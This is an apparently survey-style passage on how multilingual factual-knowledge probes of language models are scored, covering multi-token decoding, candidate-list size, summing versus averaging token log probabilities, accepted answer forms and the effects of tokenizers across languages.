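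The choice of format can matter in languages with English-like word order too. Llama-2-7B got 53.9% of KLAR's Chinese questions right, writing out each answer in full. On Semenov and Sennrich's Chinese sentences, where it chose among 51 candidates, it scored 2% with templates and 6% with Google's translations. Random guessing would score about 2%. Semenov and Sennrich found no technical fault and suspected the tokenizer. The two tests use different facts, but the KLAR result makes it unlikely that the model lacks this knowledge in Chinese.

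Semenov and Sennrich are wary of formats other than sentence completion, because a model might do well on them through later training in following instructions rather than factual recall. They would rather reword the sentences so that the object comes last. Most verb-final languages allow this for emphasis, but fluent speakers would have to check the result.

KLAR's wording also has flaws. GPT-3.5 wrote and translated its templates, and Wang and colleagues reviewed only the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese ones by hand. They checked the others by translating them back into English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found translation errors and wrong answers in the dataset and rebuilt it with facts checked against Wikidata.

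### Which answers count as correct

Many people and places have more than one name, and a strict scorer marks all but one of them wrong. mLAMA accepts only the main Wikidata name in its dictionary form. Jiang and colleagues accepted any Wikidata alias, such as "America" or "the US" for the United States, and ignored capitalization.

More than 400 of multilingual BERT's errors were sorted by type. About 3% of all the model's predictions were correct but missing from the list of accepted answers. For example, it named "BMW" as the maker of a motorcycle where Wikidata has "BMW Motorrad". Fewer than 1% had the right name in the wrong grammatical form.

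These shares are small, but they matter because the scores themselves were low. Counting such answers would raise accuracy in English from 19.9% to 22.3%, or by about an eighth, and in Greek from 12.0% to 15.9%, or by almost a third. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that strict scoring lowers accuracy more in Greek than in English.

Semenov and Sennrich found that, in eight relations where the object should change its form, Llama 2 ranked the inflected form about six to nine places above the dictionary form on average in the four Slavic languages. This happened even with mLAMA's templates, for which only the dictionary form officially counts. Semenov and Sennrich accepted both forms for every wording, so they scored the templates more generously than standard mLAMA scoring would.

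Also accepting all Wikidata aliases and the English names raised R@1 by another three to six points in the Slavic languages but hardly changed the ranking of the three wordings. Volunteers enter both the main names and the aliases, so well-documented languages probably have longer lists of accepted answers and therefore more lenient scoring.

Testers must also decide whether an answer in the wrong language counts. Jiang and colleagues trained multilingual BERT further on Wikipedia sentences in which they had swapped names between Greek and English. The retrained model answered "mathematics", in English, when asked in Greek what category theory is part of. It scored 9.3% on Greek prompts when only Greek answers counted and 18.4% when English ones counted too. Counting only Greek answers better measures what a Greek speaker would get from the model, while counting both better measures which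 facts the model has stored.

Free-form answers from generative models are mostly graded by matching text or by having a second model judge them. Text matching works better in some languages than in others. A search for *Ankara* finds it in the Turkish *Ankara'da* ("in Ankara"), but a search for *Москва* ("Moscow") misses the Russian *в Москве* ("in Moscow") because the case ending changes the last letter.

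*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) scored the same answers by exact match and with an AI judge. The judge generally gave higher scores, and the difference was more noticeable in languages with rich inflection or less standardised spelling, such as Bengali, Swahili, Icelandic and Japanese. Exact matching therefore makes the gap between these languages and English look wider.

When a language model judges the answers, the tester has to set its rules. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages, the judge is Google's Gemma 3 12B. It accepts both "Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj" and "Shivaji Raje Bhosle" as the founder of the Maratha Empire, but rejects any answer that is not in the language of the question. Because the judge may be least reliable in the languages where testers need it most, the researchers also score the same 3,471 answers from each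 model with two stricter text-matching rules, which anyone can rerun on the published answers.

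## Getting and scoring answers of several tokens

LAMA only includes facts with single-token answers. This limit excludes more facts in other languages, where tokenizers split names into pieces more often than in English. Kassner and colleagues note, for example, that multilingual BERT has a token for "Hamburg" but splits the French spelling "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "bourg".

A generative model can write a long name one token at a time and then stop, but a masked model predicts exactly one token for each mask in the sentence. The tester therefore has to decide how many masks to put into the sentence before the model predicts anything, even though the right number depends on the answer.

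### Filling several blanks

Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by trying every length up to a maximum, M. They set M at five for English, French, Dutch and Spanish, where more than 90% of names fit into five tokens, and at ten for most other languages. For each length *m* from 1 to M, the procedure is:

1. Put *m* masks in the blank.
2. Have the model fill them, and record the probability of each chosen token, called its confidence, *c*.
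3. Optionally, refine the result by masking one token again and having the model predict it anew with all the other tokens visible.
4. Add up the logarithms of the confidences: *v*(*m*) = log *c*₁ + log *c*₂ + … + log *c*ₘ

The model's answer is the filling with the highest *v*(*m*).

Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of filling the masks in step 2:

- All at once: token *k* = the *w* with the highest P(mask *k* = *w* | all *m* masks open)
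- Left to right: token *k* = the *w* with the highest P(mask *k* = *w* | masks 1 to *k* − 1 filled, the rest open)
- By confidence: find the open mask whose top token has the highest probability, fill it, and repeat with the masks that remain

They illustrate the difference with three masks in "Barack Obama is a ____ by profession". Filling them all at once gives "United of president", because the model chooses each word without knowing the other two. Filling them from left to right gives "United State President". When the model fills them in order of confidence, it starts with the last word and produces "minister of cabinet", which is wrong but reads like a job.

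Refinement can also go left to right, repeating until a full pass changes nothing. Alternatively, the model can keep re-predicting whichever token it is least confident in until the prediction doesn't change.

For the prompt "The capital of India is ____", multilingual BERT answered "Rajasthan" when it filled the masks all at once and "New Delhi" with the best method. The method can change which answer length scores highest, as these invented numbers show. Suppose that with one mask the model's best guess is "Mumbai", with a probability of 0.2, so *v*(1) = log 0.2 = −1.61. With two masks, it fills the second with "Delhi" at 0.4 and then, with "Delhi" in place, fills the first with "New" at 0.9. That gives *v*(2) = log 0.4 + log 0.9 = −1.02, so the model answers "New Delhi". If it had filled both masks at once, "New" might have had a probability of only 0.3, for a sum of −2.12, and the model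 would have answered "Mumbai".

### What better decoding gained, and where

The table shows multilingual BERT's accuracy on X-FACTR, averaged over relations. The methods in the last three rows add further steps to confidence-based filling and refinement.

| Filling | Refinement or added step | English, all | English, one token | English, several tokens | Chinese, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | none | 13.57% | 22.40% | 5.57% | 2.50% |
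| Left to right | none | 13.54% | 20.37% | 6.60% | 5.06% |
| By confidence | none | 13.64% | 19.53% | 7.38% | 6.55% |
| By confidence | left to right | 13.73% | 19.48% | 7.57% | 6.79% |
| By confidence | by confidence | 13.72% | 19.44% | 7.48% | 6.62% |
| By confidence | length normalisation | 8.60% | 9.43% | 6.18% | 3.96% |
| By confidence | recomputed confidences | 12.00% | 12.91% | 10.08% | 5.89% |
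| By confidence | beam search | 10.84% | 9.29% | 11.06% | 6.34% |

Length normalisation divides *v*(*m*) by the number of masks. Recomputing updates every token's confidence whenever a neighbouring token changes. Beam search keeps several promising fillings at each step, rather than only the best one.

Confidence-based filling with left-to-right refinement nearly tripled accuracy in Chinese but left overall accuracy in English unchanged, because it gained about as much on long answers as it lost on short ones. This trade-off was largest with beam search, which doubled accuracy on answers of several tokens but lowered overall accuracy because accuracy on one-token answers fell by more than half.

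Losses occur when a longer wrong answer gets higher confidence than a correct one-token answer. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ____", the model's correct one-token answer is "Spanish", but the best method for long answers found "his own words" with higher confidence. Chinese had few correct one-token answers to lose, since fewer than 1% of its answers are a single token.

According to Jiang and colleagues, confidence-based decoding helps languages with a small or medium amount of available text and hurts those with a lot. The share of one-token answers fits their detailed results at least as well as the amount of text does. Accuracy fell in Swahili (from 6.24% to 6.02%) and Tagalog (from 5.41% to 4.62%), which have little text but many one-token answers. It rose in Russian (from 1.87% to 2.54%) and Japanese (from 0.85% to 1.51%), which have much more text but few one-token answers.

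How the model first filled the masks mattered more than refinement. Jiang and colleagues suspect that refinement cannot correct poor initial predictions because each prediction depends heavily on the ones before it. The full procedure took between 20 minutes and two hours per language on one graphics card.

To measure how many errors came from choosing the wrong answer length, X-FACTR also gave the model the correct number of masks. Accuracy rose by an average of 75% across languages, a relative gain equivalent to going from 8% to 14%, but stayed below 20%. The correct number of masks is also a hint, because it rules out answers of any other length. LAMA gave this hint on every question by using one mask and only one-token answers, which is one reason its English scores were so much higher than X-FACTR's.

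Another way to handle long answers is to relax the scoring. Zhao and colleagues compared a strict rule that requires the whole answer to match with one that also counts partial matches. The lenient rule gave noticeably higher scores on mLAMA for both multilingual BERT and XLM-R. They take this as a sign that accepting only one standard form of each answer is too narrow. However, the lenient rule may also credit some wrong answers that share a piece with the right one.

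### Choosing from a list

Typed querying, which Kassner and colleagues used for mLAMA, avoids the problem of length by having the model choose from a list of candidate answers. The list for a relation holds all the objects that occur with it in the dataset, such as all the cities in the birthplace facts. In untyped querying, the model can fill the masks with any tokens in its vocabulary.

Each candidate has a known length, so the tester doesn't have to guess it. For a candidate *e* that the tokenizer splits into *l* tokens, *e*₁ to *e*ₗ, the score is the average log probability of its tokens in the template with *l* masks:

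score(*e*) = (1/*l*) × [log P(mask 1 = *e*₁) + … + log P(mask *l* = *e*ₗ)]

The tester runs the model once for each number of masks, up to the number of tokens in the longest candidate, and takes every candidate's score from those runs. "Hambourg" gets its score from the template with two masks and "Paris" from the template with one. The tester counts the candidate with the highest average score over its tokens as the model's answer.

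For answers of several tokens, mean P@1 over the 53 languages was 0.17 with typed querying and 0.03 without it. Much of this gain is unrelated to answer length. In English prompts about where someone was born, multilingual BERT tends to fill the blank with a year, which also fits after "was born in". Typed querying prevents this by limiting the answers to a list of cities.

Jiang and colleagues sorted errors by type, and their results suggest how much a list could help. Some answers were uninformative words, such as "him" for what Switzerland is named after. Others were non-words, things of the wrong type or related things, such as a country instead of a city. Together these made up 39% of all answers in English, 26% in Spanish and 40% in Greek. Jiang and colleagues suggest that limiting the model to the right kind of answer could prevent such errors, although the answer could still be wrong.

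Typed querying therefore tests whether a model can pick out the right answer, which is easier than producing it. Kassner and colleagues argue that it measures knowledge more cleanly, because untyped scores also depend on whether the model can infer what type of answer the sentence needs and on how well a word fits the grammar.

### How the length of the list changes the score

A model that guesses evenly among *n* candidates is right 1/*n* of the time, so a shorter list gives a higher score for the same knowledge. *Language Representation Projection* (2023) reports that mLAMA's lists average about 90 candidates per relation, so guessing would score roughly 1%, or somewhat more for relations with short lists. The same study used the full lists for multilingual BERT but only ten candidates for the generative model BLOOM, because it had to run BLOOM on a complete sentence for every candidate.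 Guessing would score about 10% for BLOOM.

Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, went further when they tested their model XGLM on mLAMA, cutting each list to the right answer and two wrong ones chosen at random. They did this to save time and the cost of querying GPT-3. Guessing would score 33%. XGLM scored above 60% in the languages other than English, while the version of GPT-3 they tested did much worse in languages with less text.

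If a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses evenly on the rest, it scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

If a model guesses at random among three candidates whenever it doesn't know a fact, a score of 60% corresponds to knowing 40% of the facts. This is a rough guide, because a model that partly knows a fact may rule out one of the wrong answers. Still, XGLM's 60% is weak evidence that it knows more than multilingual BERT, which scored 35% in English with the full lists.

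Short candidate lists also make the gap between languages look smaller. Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts in English and 20% in another language, and guesses the rest. With 90 candidates it would score about 60% in English and 21% in the other language, or about a third of the English score. With three candidates it would score 73% and 47%, or nearly two-thirds of the English score. Relative precision doesn't correct for this, because guessing adds more to the lower score.

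If a tester builds the candidate list from the facts available in each language, a poorly documented language may have fewer candidates and therefore an easier test. Semenov and Sennrich limited this effect by keeping only relations with enough candidates.

Long lists of possible answers don't remove the advantage of default answers. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, point out that 72% of the facts in LAMA's relation between places and continents have the answer "Antarctica", because Wikidata has entries for many small Antarctic islands. They built an English test of 7,731 facts in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often. Random guessing scores 4.7% on it, and the 22 models they tested scored between 11.4% and 66.9%.

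### Adding or averaging

To rank candidates of different lengths, a tester has to combine each candidate's token log probabilities into one number, by adding or averaging them. Wiland and colleagues explain the difference with the words "gift", which is one token, and "souvenir", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". After "so" and "uven", the model is almost certain to predict "ir", so that token's log probability is close to zero and raises the average.

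With invented numbers, suppose "gift" has a probability of 0.05, and the three pieces of "souvenir" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99.

| Word | Sum of log probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| gift | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| souvenir | −5.31 | −1.77 |

"Gift" is about ten times as probable as "souvenir", and the sum ranks it first. The average ranks "souvenir" first.

In their experiments, the average tended to give lower accuracy than the sum, and they recommend the sum for both masked and generative models. Jiang and colleagues tried the same kind of averaging in X-FACTR, as length normalisation, because they were concerned that a plain sum would favour short answers. It lowered accuracy from 13.72% to 8.60% in English and from 6.62% to 3.96% in Chinese.

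Most multilingual studies have nevertheless ranked candidates by the average likelihood of their tokens. Qi and colleagues did so for BMLAMA in 2023, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still does. Lin and colleagues considered both methods and chose the average, leaving out the opening words that all candidates share. But they based that choice on tasks that involve choosing story endings and judging whether one sentence follows from another, so it is weak evidence about how to score answers to factual questions.

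Averaging makes more sense for Kassner and colleagues' version of typed querying than for generative models. In their version, the model scores each piece of a name with all the other pieces masked. In "Hambourg", for example, "bourg" gets no boost from "Ham", so a plain sum would probably penalise long names too much. The evidence against averaging comes from methods in which the model is given at least some of the other pieces.

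Summing and averaging token scores can each affect languages differently. A city's name may be one token in English and four in Bengali, while a competing answer is short in both, so averaging could help the city in Bengali and make no difference in English. *PolyFact* reduces the problem by choosing wrong options of similar length to the right one, although options that match in one language may not match in another. Wiland and colleagues preferred the sum, but they tested only English.

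The scoring formula can also distort comparisons between types of model. For masked models, Qi and colleagues average over the candidate's tokens, with all of them masked at once. For models such as mT5, they average over the same tokens but predict each one from those before it. For left-to-right models, they average over the whole sentence. Wiland and colleagues found that scoring only the answer's tokens gave significantly lower accuracy than scoring the complete sentence, so a difference between two types of model on BMLAMA may partly come from the formulas.

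Their own method scores complete sentences for both masked and generative models. For a masked model, they hide each token in turn, along with any later pieces of the same word, so that the model can't use the end of a word to predict its beginning. They then add up the tokens' log probabilities. On this measure, RoBERTa-large, a masked model, scored 21.5%, and GPT-2 medium, a generative model of the same size, scored 19.0%.

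### Ranking candidates or writing the answer

Generative models can also answer without a list of candidate answers. The model then decides how long its answer is, and the tester needs a rule for scoring it. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* requires the output to begin with the expected answer, while *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) accepts any output that contains it. If the expected answer is "Paris", then "It is Paris" fails under the first rule and passes under the second, but the second rule also accepts "Lyon, not Paris". The first study also limits the output to ten tokens, which could cut off long names in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

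*PolyFact* tested the same models both ways. For its own facts, it ranked four options by average log probability, so guessing scores 25%. It also had the models write answers to KLAR's questions. The two tests use different facts, so their scores are not directly comparable, but changes within one model are informative.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B further in several ways. One method, DCO, pushes the model towards the same probability distribution in every language. Another uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing correct answers in all twelve languages. Both raised ranking accuracy by 5.2 points in the better-resourced languages, so ranking candidates alone would not have shown a difference between them. On KLAR, in the languages used for training, DCO lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 9.4.

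Ranking accuracy can also stay almost the same when a model gets worse at writing answers. When the researchers continued training OLMo-2-7B, a mostly English model, on translated texts, its ranking accuracy in the better-resourced languages barely changed (−0.2 points), but its accuracy on KLAR fell by 7.5 points. They conclude that the extra training disrupted the way the model writes answers rather than erasing its knowledge. DCO raised this model's ranking accuracy by only 0.9 points but its writing accuracy by 6.3, so ranking doesn't always make a method look better than writing does.

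One reason for the difference is that a list of options excludes answers in the wrong language. In a Spanish example, the inner layers of OLMo-2 ranked "London" high and "Londres" far down. Given only Spanish options, the model can't choose "London" and may still prefer "Londres" to the other cities. If it has to write the answer, it may get the question wrong even though it has stored the fact.

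Ranking candidate answers is better for finding out whether a model has stored a fact, provided that every language has the same candidates and the tester reports the chance level. Having the model write the answer is a better test of what a speaker of the language would get from it, since people who ask questions rarely supply a list of possible answers.

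## How the tokenizer changes the score

Multilingual BERT uses a single vocabulary of 119,547 tokens for all its languages, as Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues note in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*. A name that is one token in one language may need five or six in another. This affects a language's score by changing how many of the answers are short and easy, and it can also change the probability that a model gives to the same name.

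### Which languages have one-token answers

In X-FACTR, the answer is a single token in multilingual BERT's tokenizer for 41% of the English facts (18,903 of 45,684) and 0.9% of the Chinese facts (210 of 23,142). The table shows ten of the dataset's 23 languages. The accuracy figures, from Jiang and colleagues, are for multilingual BERT when it fills all the blanks at once.

| Language | Family | Script | One-token answers | P@1, one token | P@1, several tokens | P@1, all facts |
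|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | Austronesian | Latin | 45% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Latin | 42% | 10.0% | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| English | Indo-European | Latin | 41% | 22.4% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | Latin | 29% | 17.7% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Turkish | Turkic | Latin | 16% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Russian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 13% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
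| Korean | Koreanic | Hangul | 12% | 21.1% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Greek | Indo-European | Greek | 6% | 20.8% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | Japonic | Japanese | 5% | 7.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | 0.9% | 9.6% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The share of one-token answers follows script much more closely than language family. Each of the 14 languages in X-FACTR that use the Latin alphabet has a larger share than any of the nine that don't. Turkish has the lowest share in the Latin group, at 16%, and Russian has the highest outside it, at 13%. The share varies widely within the Indo-European family, from 41% in English to 0.6% in Bengali.

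Jiang and colleagues observe that languages with a lot of text have more one-token answers than languages with little. That holds for English, French, Dutch and Spanish, but Ilokano, which has the fewest facts in the dataset, has the largest share of one-token answers, at 52%. A more likely explanation is that languages with the same alphabet often spell names the same way. English, Tagalog and Swahili all write "Berlin", so the same token works for all three, but the Greek name, *Βερολίνο*, needs different tokens. In Chinese text, the tokenizer separates every character, so only a one-character name can be a single token.

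Multilingual BERT does much better on one-token answers than on longer ones in all ten languages. Under LAMA's rule of admitting only one-token answers, it would score almost as well in Korean and Greek as in English. When facts with longer answers are included, its English score is about three times its score in either Korean or Greek.

The mix of one-token and longer answers can reverse the ranking of two languages, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Multilingual BERT does better in Korean than in Tagalog on both one-token and longer answers, but its overall score is higher in Tagalog because Tagalog has nearly four times the share of one-token answers, which are easier.

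A name usually gets its own token because it is common in the text the tokenizer learned from. Korean's 1,964 one-token facts are therefore probably about better-known things than the other 14,134, so it would be wrong to treat the one-token scores as the fair ones.

### The effect of LAMA's shared vocabulary

LAMA's other rule limits answers to tokens that all its models share. This should also raise scores, because it favours common words and removes some wrong options. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is why BERT scored 31.1% on LAMA's Wikidata facts but only 25.5% on X-FACTR's English facts with one-token answers.

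However, the 31.1% comes from the English version of BERT and the 25.5% from multilingual BERT. When Jiang and colleagues ran the English version on X-FACTR, it scored 31.2% on one-token answers, without a shared vocabulary and without being given the answer's length. The change of model could therefore account for the whole difference.

The shared vocabulary may still have helped. X-FACTR raises scores by accepting alternative names and lowers them by letting the model pick a longer wrong answer, so the close match between 31.1% and 31.2% could be a coincidence. Separating these effects would require scoring one model on one set of facts with and without the rule.

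English BERT scored 17.9% overall on X-FACTR, pulled down by its 5.9% on answers longer than one token. Restricting the test to one-token answers would raise that score, but it would also discard 59% of X-FACTR's facts in English, 94% in Greek and 99% in Chinese.

### How much of a gap the mix of answers explains

To see how much the mix of short and long answers contributes to a gap, a tester can give two languages the same mix and check how much of the gap remains. If *s* is the share of one-token answers, a language's score is roughly:

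score ≈ *s* × P@1 on one-token answers + (1 − *s*) × P@1 on longer answers

With the figures for multilingual BERT in English and Chinese, this gives:

- English: 0.414 × 22.40 + 0.586 × 5.57 = 12.5%
- Chinese: 0.009 × 9.61 + 0.991 × 2.22 = 2.3%

The gap is 10.2 points. Exchanging the two mixes gives the other two scores in this table.

| Mix of answers | Score with English accuracy | Score with Chinese accuracy | Gap |
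|---|---|---|---|
| English mix (41.4% one-token) | 12.5% | 5.3% | 7.3 points |
| Chinese mix (0.9% one-token) | 5.7% | 2.3% | 3.4 points |

If Chinese had the English mix of one-token and longer answers, its score would rise by 3.0 points, about 29% of the gap between the two languages. If English had the Chinese mix, its score would fall by 6.8 points, about two-thirds of the gap. The results differ because the model is 16.8 points more accurate on one-token answers than on longer ones in English, but 7.4 points more accurate in Chinese. Neither result is more correct, so a tester should report both.

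These figures are approximate because Jiang and colleagues averaged their scores over relations, whereas the shares count individual facts. The formula therefore gives 12.5% and 2.3%, while they report 13.6% and 2.5%. The Chinese score for one-token answers also comes from only 210 facts.

The result also depends on how the model fills the blanks. With confidence-based filling, its accuracy is 19.5% on one-token answers and 7.4% on longer ones in English, and 5.3% and 6.4% in Chinese. Giving English the Chinese mix of answer lengths would close about 82% of the gap, but giving Chinese the English mix would widen it by 7%, because the model does worse on one-token Chinese answers than on longer ones. The overall Chinese score is 6.55%, higher than the score for either group. This is possible because scores are averaged over relations, and the two groups of answers are spread differently across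 them.

Nearly all of the Chinese answers are long, and on long answers English scores only one point higher than Chinese with this method. Much of the large apparent difference in knowledge between the two languages therefore comes from the short English answers, although both languages score low on long answers.

### Whole names and split names

A tokenizer could also affect the score directly, by lowering the probability of a name that it splits. Comparing whole names with split ones can't isolate this effect, because split names are usually rarer. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the way tokenizers build their vocabularies.

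Byte-pair encoding, a common tokenization method, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen, such as 32,000 tokens. Lesci and colleagues continued the process past this cutoff to see which tokens would have come next. The strings just before and just after the cutoff are about equally common, but the tokenizer keeps only the earlier ones whole, so a sudden drop in probability at the cutoff must come from the tokenizer.

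This is a regression discontinuity design, the method that social scientists use when they compare students who barely passed an exam with students who barely failed. For the strings near the cutoff, the researchers fitted:

average log probability of the string = *f*(rank) + *ψ* × *W*

Here *f* is a smooth trend over the order in which tokens join the vocabulary, *W* is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for others, and *ψ* is the effect of being in the vocabulary.

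In a model with 57 million parameters, strings in the vocabulary had an average log probability of −7.72, and strings outside it averaged −10.60. This difference of 2.88 means that a string kept whole was about 17 times as probable as one the tokenizer split. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. A perfect model would show no difference, since the text is the same either way.

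It isn't clear how far this applies to today's large models. The effect shrank between 57 million and 340 million parameters but barely changed between 340 million and 850 million, and in the larger models it did not fall during training. These models are very small by current standards, and Lesci and colleagues trained them only on English.

A lower probability for split names turns a correct answer into a wrong one only if it changes the order of the candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right city is one token with a probability of 0.30, and a wrong city has 0.20. If another tokenizer splits the right city in two and its probability falls by a factor of 2.7, to 0.11, the wrong city wins. If that tokenizer splits both cities and both probabilities fall by the same factor, the right one stays ahead. The effect on P@1 therefore depends on how unevenly the tokenizer splits the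 candidates, which an average over the whole language does not capture.

Averaging over a name's tokens would overcorrect. In the 57-million-parameter model, a string split into two tokens averages −5.30 per token, compared with −7.72 for a string kept as one token.

Tokenization also complicates scores for masked models, because a short piece of hidden text is easier to predict than a long one. In *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023) trained small masked models in 20 languages with different tokenizers of the same vocabulary size. They scored each hidden token by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model ranks the right token first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

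| Tokenizer | Characters per token | Hidden tokens, mean reciprocal rank (× 100) | Finding names in text, F1 | Tagging parts of speech, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 2.89 | 52.6 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 3.43 | 40.5 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

The model with the shorter tokens was better at filling in hidden tokens and worse at the two language tasks. The correlation between token length and the hidden-token score was −0.91, probably because a short token has fewer plausible fillers and the tokens next to it often reveal what it is. If two masked models have different tokenizers, as multilingual BERT and XLM-R do, a difference in their raw hidden-token scores may be weak evidence of which has learned more.

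### Models with matched text and tokenizers

If tokenizers and training text caused the whole gap between two languages, matching both should remove it. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried this with English and Spanish in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* They trained one set of models on 120 billion tokens of English text and another on a machine translation of the same text into Spanish. Each language had its own 128,000-token tokenizer, which averaged about 5.0 characters per token in English and 5.1 in Spanish.

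They then tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions that they had translated into Spanish. The table shows the one-billion-parameter models' accuracy under five ways of scoring the same questions.

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood of each option | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Divided by the number of characters | 66.6% | 60.7% | 5.9 |
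| Divided by the number of tokens | 65.7% | 57.7% | 8.0 |
| Minus the option's log probability without the question | 61.2% | 56.9% | 4.4 |
| Model writes the answer | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |

The 5.3-point gap remained even though the tokenizers compressed both languages equally well. Dividing by the number of tokens widened the gap, but it disappeared when the models wrote their own answers.

Janeiro and colleagues attribute the gap to wording. A model gives a low probability to an option worded differently from the answer it would generate, even if it has learned the fact. To test this, they replaced only the correct options with paraphrases, choosing the most probable paraphrase for each. Accuracy in the one-billion-parameter models rose by about 8 points. When they paraphrased only the wrong options, accuracy fell by about 12 points.

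Their proposed method, ParaEval, gives every option up to six wordings and scores it by the most probable one:

score of an option = the highest log P(wording | question) among its wordings

This reduced the gaps between English and Spanish to under one point. They also trained an English model on text they had translated into Spanish and back. Under standard scoring, its score also differed from the ordinary English model's, so a change in wording can produce a gap even when the language stays the same.

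The near-identical scores for written answers are weaker evidence than they seem that the models know equally much. Both models got only a third of those answers right, and a test this hard could hide a real difference. The translation may also have lost some content. Paraphrasing would probably change less in a factual probe, because the name of a city allows far fewer wordings than the phrases and short sentences used as options in a science question.

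English and Spanish are both Indo-European languages written in the Latin alphabet. The experiment shows that a gap can persist when compression is the same, but it does not show how large the wording or tokenizer effects would be in Korean or Tamil.

### Tokens per word

Researchers often use fertility, the average number of tokens per word, to measure how well a tokenizer suits a language. Gubler (2026) calculated it for seven tokenizers in *Tokka-Bench*. The tokenizer of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, has a fertility of 1.3 in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German. In Czech and Polish, fertility ranges from 2.2 to 3.7, depending on the tokenizer.

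Tokenizers have improved a lot since the first probes. GPT-2, from 2019, split the average Hindi word into 7.5 tokens. Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, fits 5.5 times as much Hindi text into each token. A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily help every language, because developers choose how to divide it among languages. Kimi K2 has a smaller vocabulary than Gemma 3 but concentrates it on Chinese, and a sample of Chinese text used 42,000 different tokens.

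Gubler warns against comparing fertility, the average number of tokens per word, between languages. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so the benchmark counts tokens per character for them instead. Gemma 3's figure of 0.37 for Thai means that a token covers nearly three characters on average, not that Thai is easier for the model than English. The problem also arises between languages that use spaces, because a Turkish word may hold as much information as an English phrase.

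Rust and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the tokenizer within a language. For Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, they trained pairs of models on the same Wikipedia text, one with a tokenizer made for the language and one with multilingual BERT's. They also gave multilingual BERT the language's own tokenizer, retraining only the vectors that represent its tokens. The model with the language's own tokenizer did better in 39 of 48 comparisons, including 19 of the 24 that changed only multilingual BERT's tokenizer.

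The largest difference was 6.1 points, on Indonesian questions about a given passage. The other tasks were finding names in text, judging sentiment, parsing sentences and tagging parts of speech. None of these tasks requires a model to recall a fact, so the results show that the tokenizer matters for processing a language but don't measure its effect on factual recall. The retrained version of multilingual BERT was also trained for 250,000 extra steps on text in the language, which may account for part of its gain.

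The evidence across languages is less consistent. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares fertility with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in five subjects, for ten large models in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with higher fertility. The slope was steepest for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where each additional token per word was associated with accuracy 18.5 points lower.

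The 50 regressions all use the same languages, so they are not independent tests, and 50 out of 50 is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 24 slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers also note that languages with little training text tend to have high fertility, because the tokenizer was trained on too little of them to learn their words. Their data cannot separate the tokenizer's effect from the effect of scarce training text.

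Global Facts is probably the most relevant of the five subjects to factual recall, and the relationship was weakest there. The average slope was −0.036, compared with −0.135 for microeconomics, and none of the ten slopes was significant after the correction.

*PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) found no reliable relationship between fertility and accuracy in models that sort customer messages in 12 languages into billing, technical and other. Across the languages, the correlation was −0.34 for an English-based model and −0.17 for a multilingual one. The English-based model split Korean, Chinese and Tamil the most, but scored 79% in Chinese and 36% in Tamil.

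The two studies disagree less than they appear to. *PolyRoute* covers only 12 languages, so a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 to be distinguishable from zero, and the data could easily miss a moderate effect, as Khan and K S acknowledge. Many of the correlations that Lundin and colleagues found for single models and subjects are weaker than that, between −0.2 and −0.4. *PolyRoute* also measures tokens per character instead of tokens per word, and its task, sorting messages such as a complaint about an invoice, takes little knowledge.

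A more direct test is to shorten the same names and see whether the model improves. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs with names in Latin letters and 8.5% with names in Devanagari, Marathi's usual script.

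The Devanagari names averaged 16.5 tokens. Five automatic methods of converting them to Latin letters cut this to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens, but the model did not reliably improve. The usual Latin spellings of the names restored its accuracy. The automatic methods reproduced those spellings for fewer than 5% of names, so the model seems to need a spelling it has seen before, not just a shorter one.

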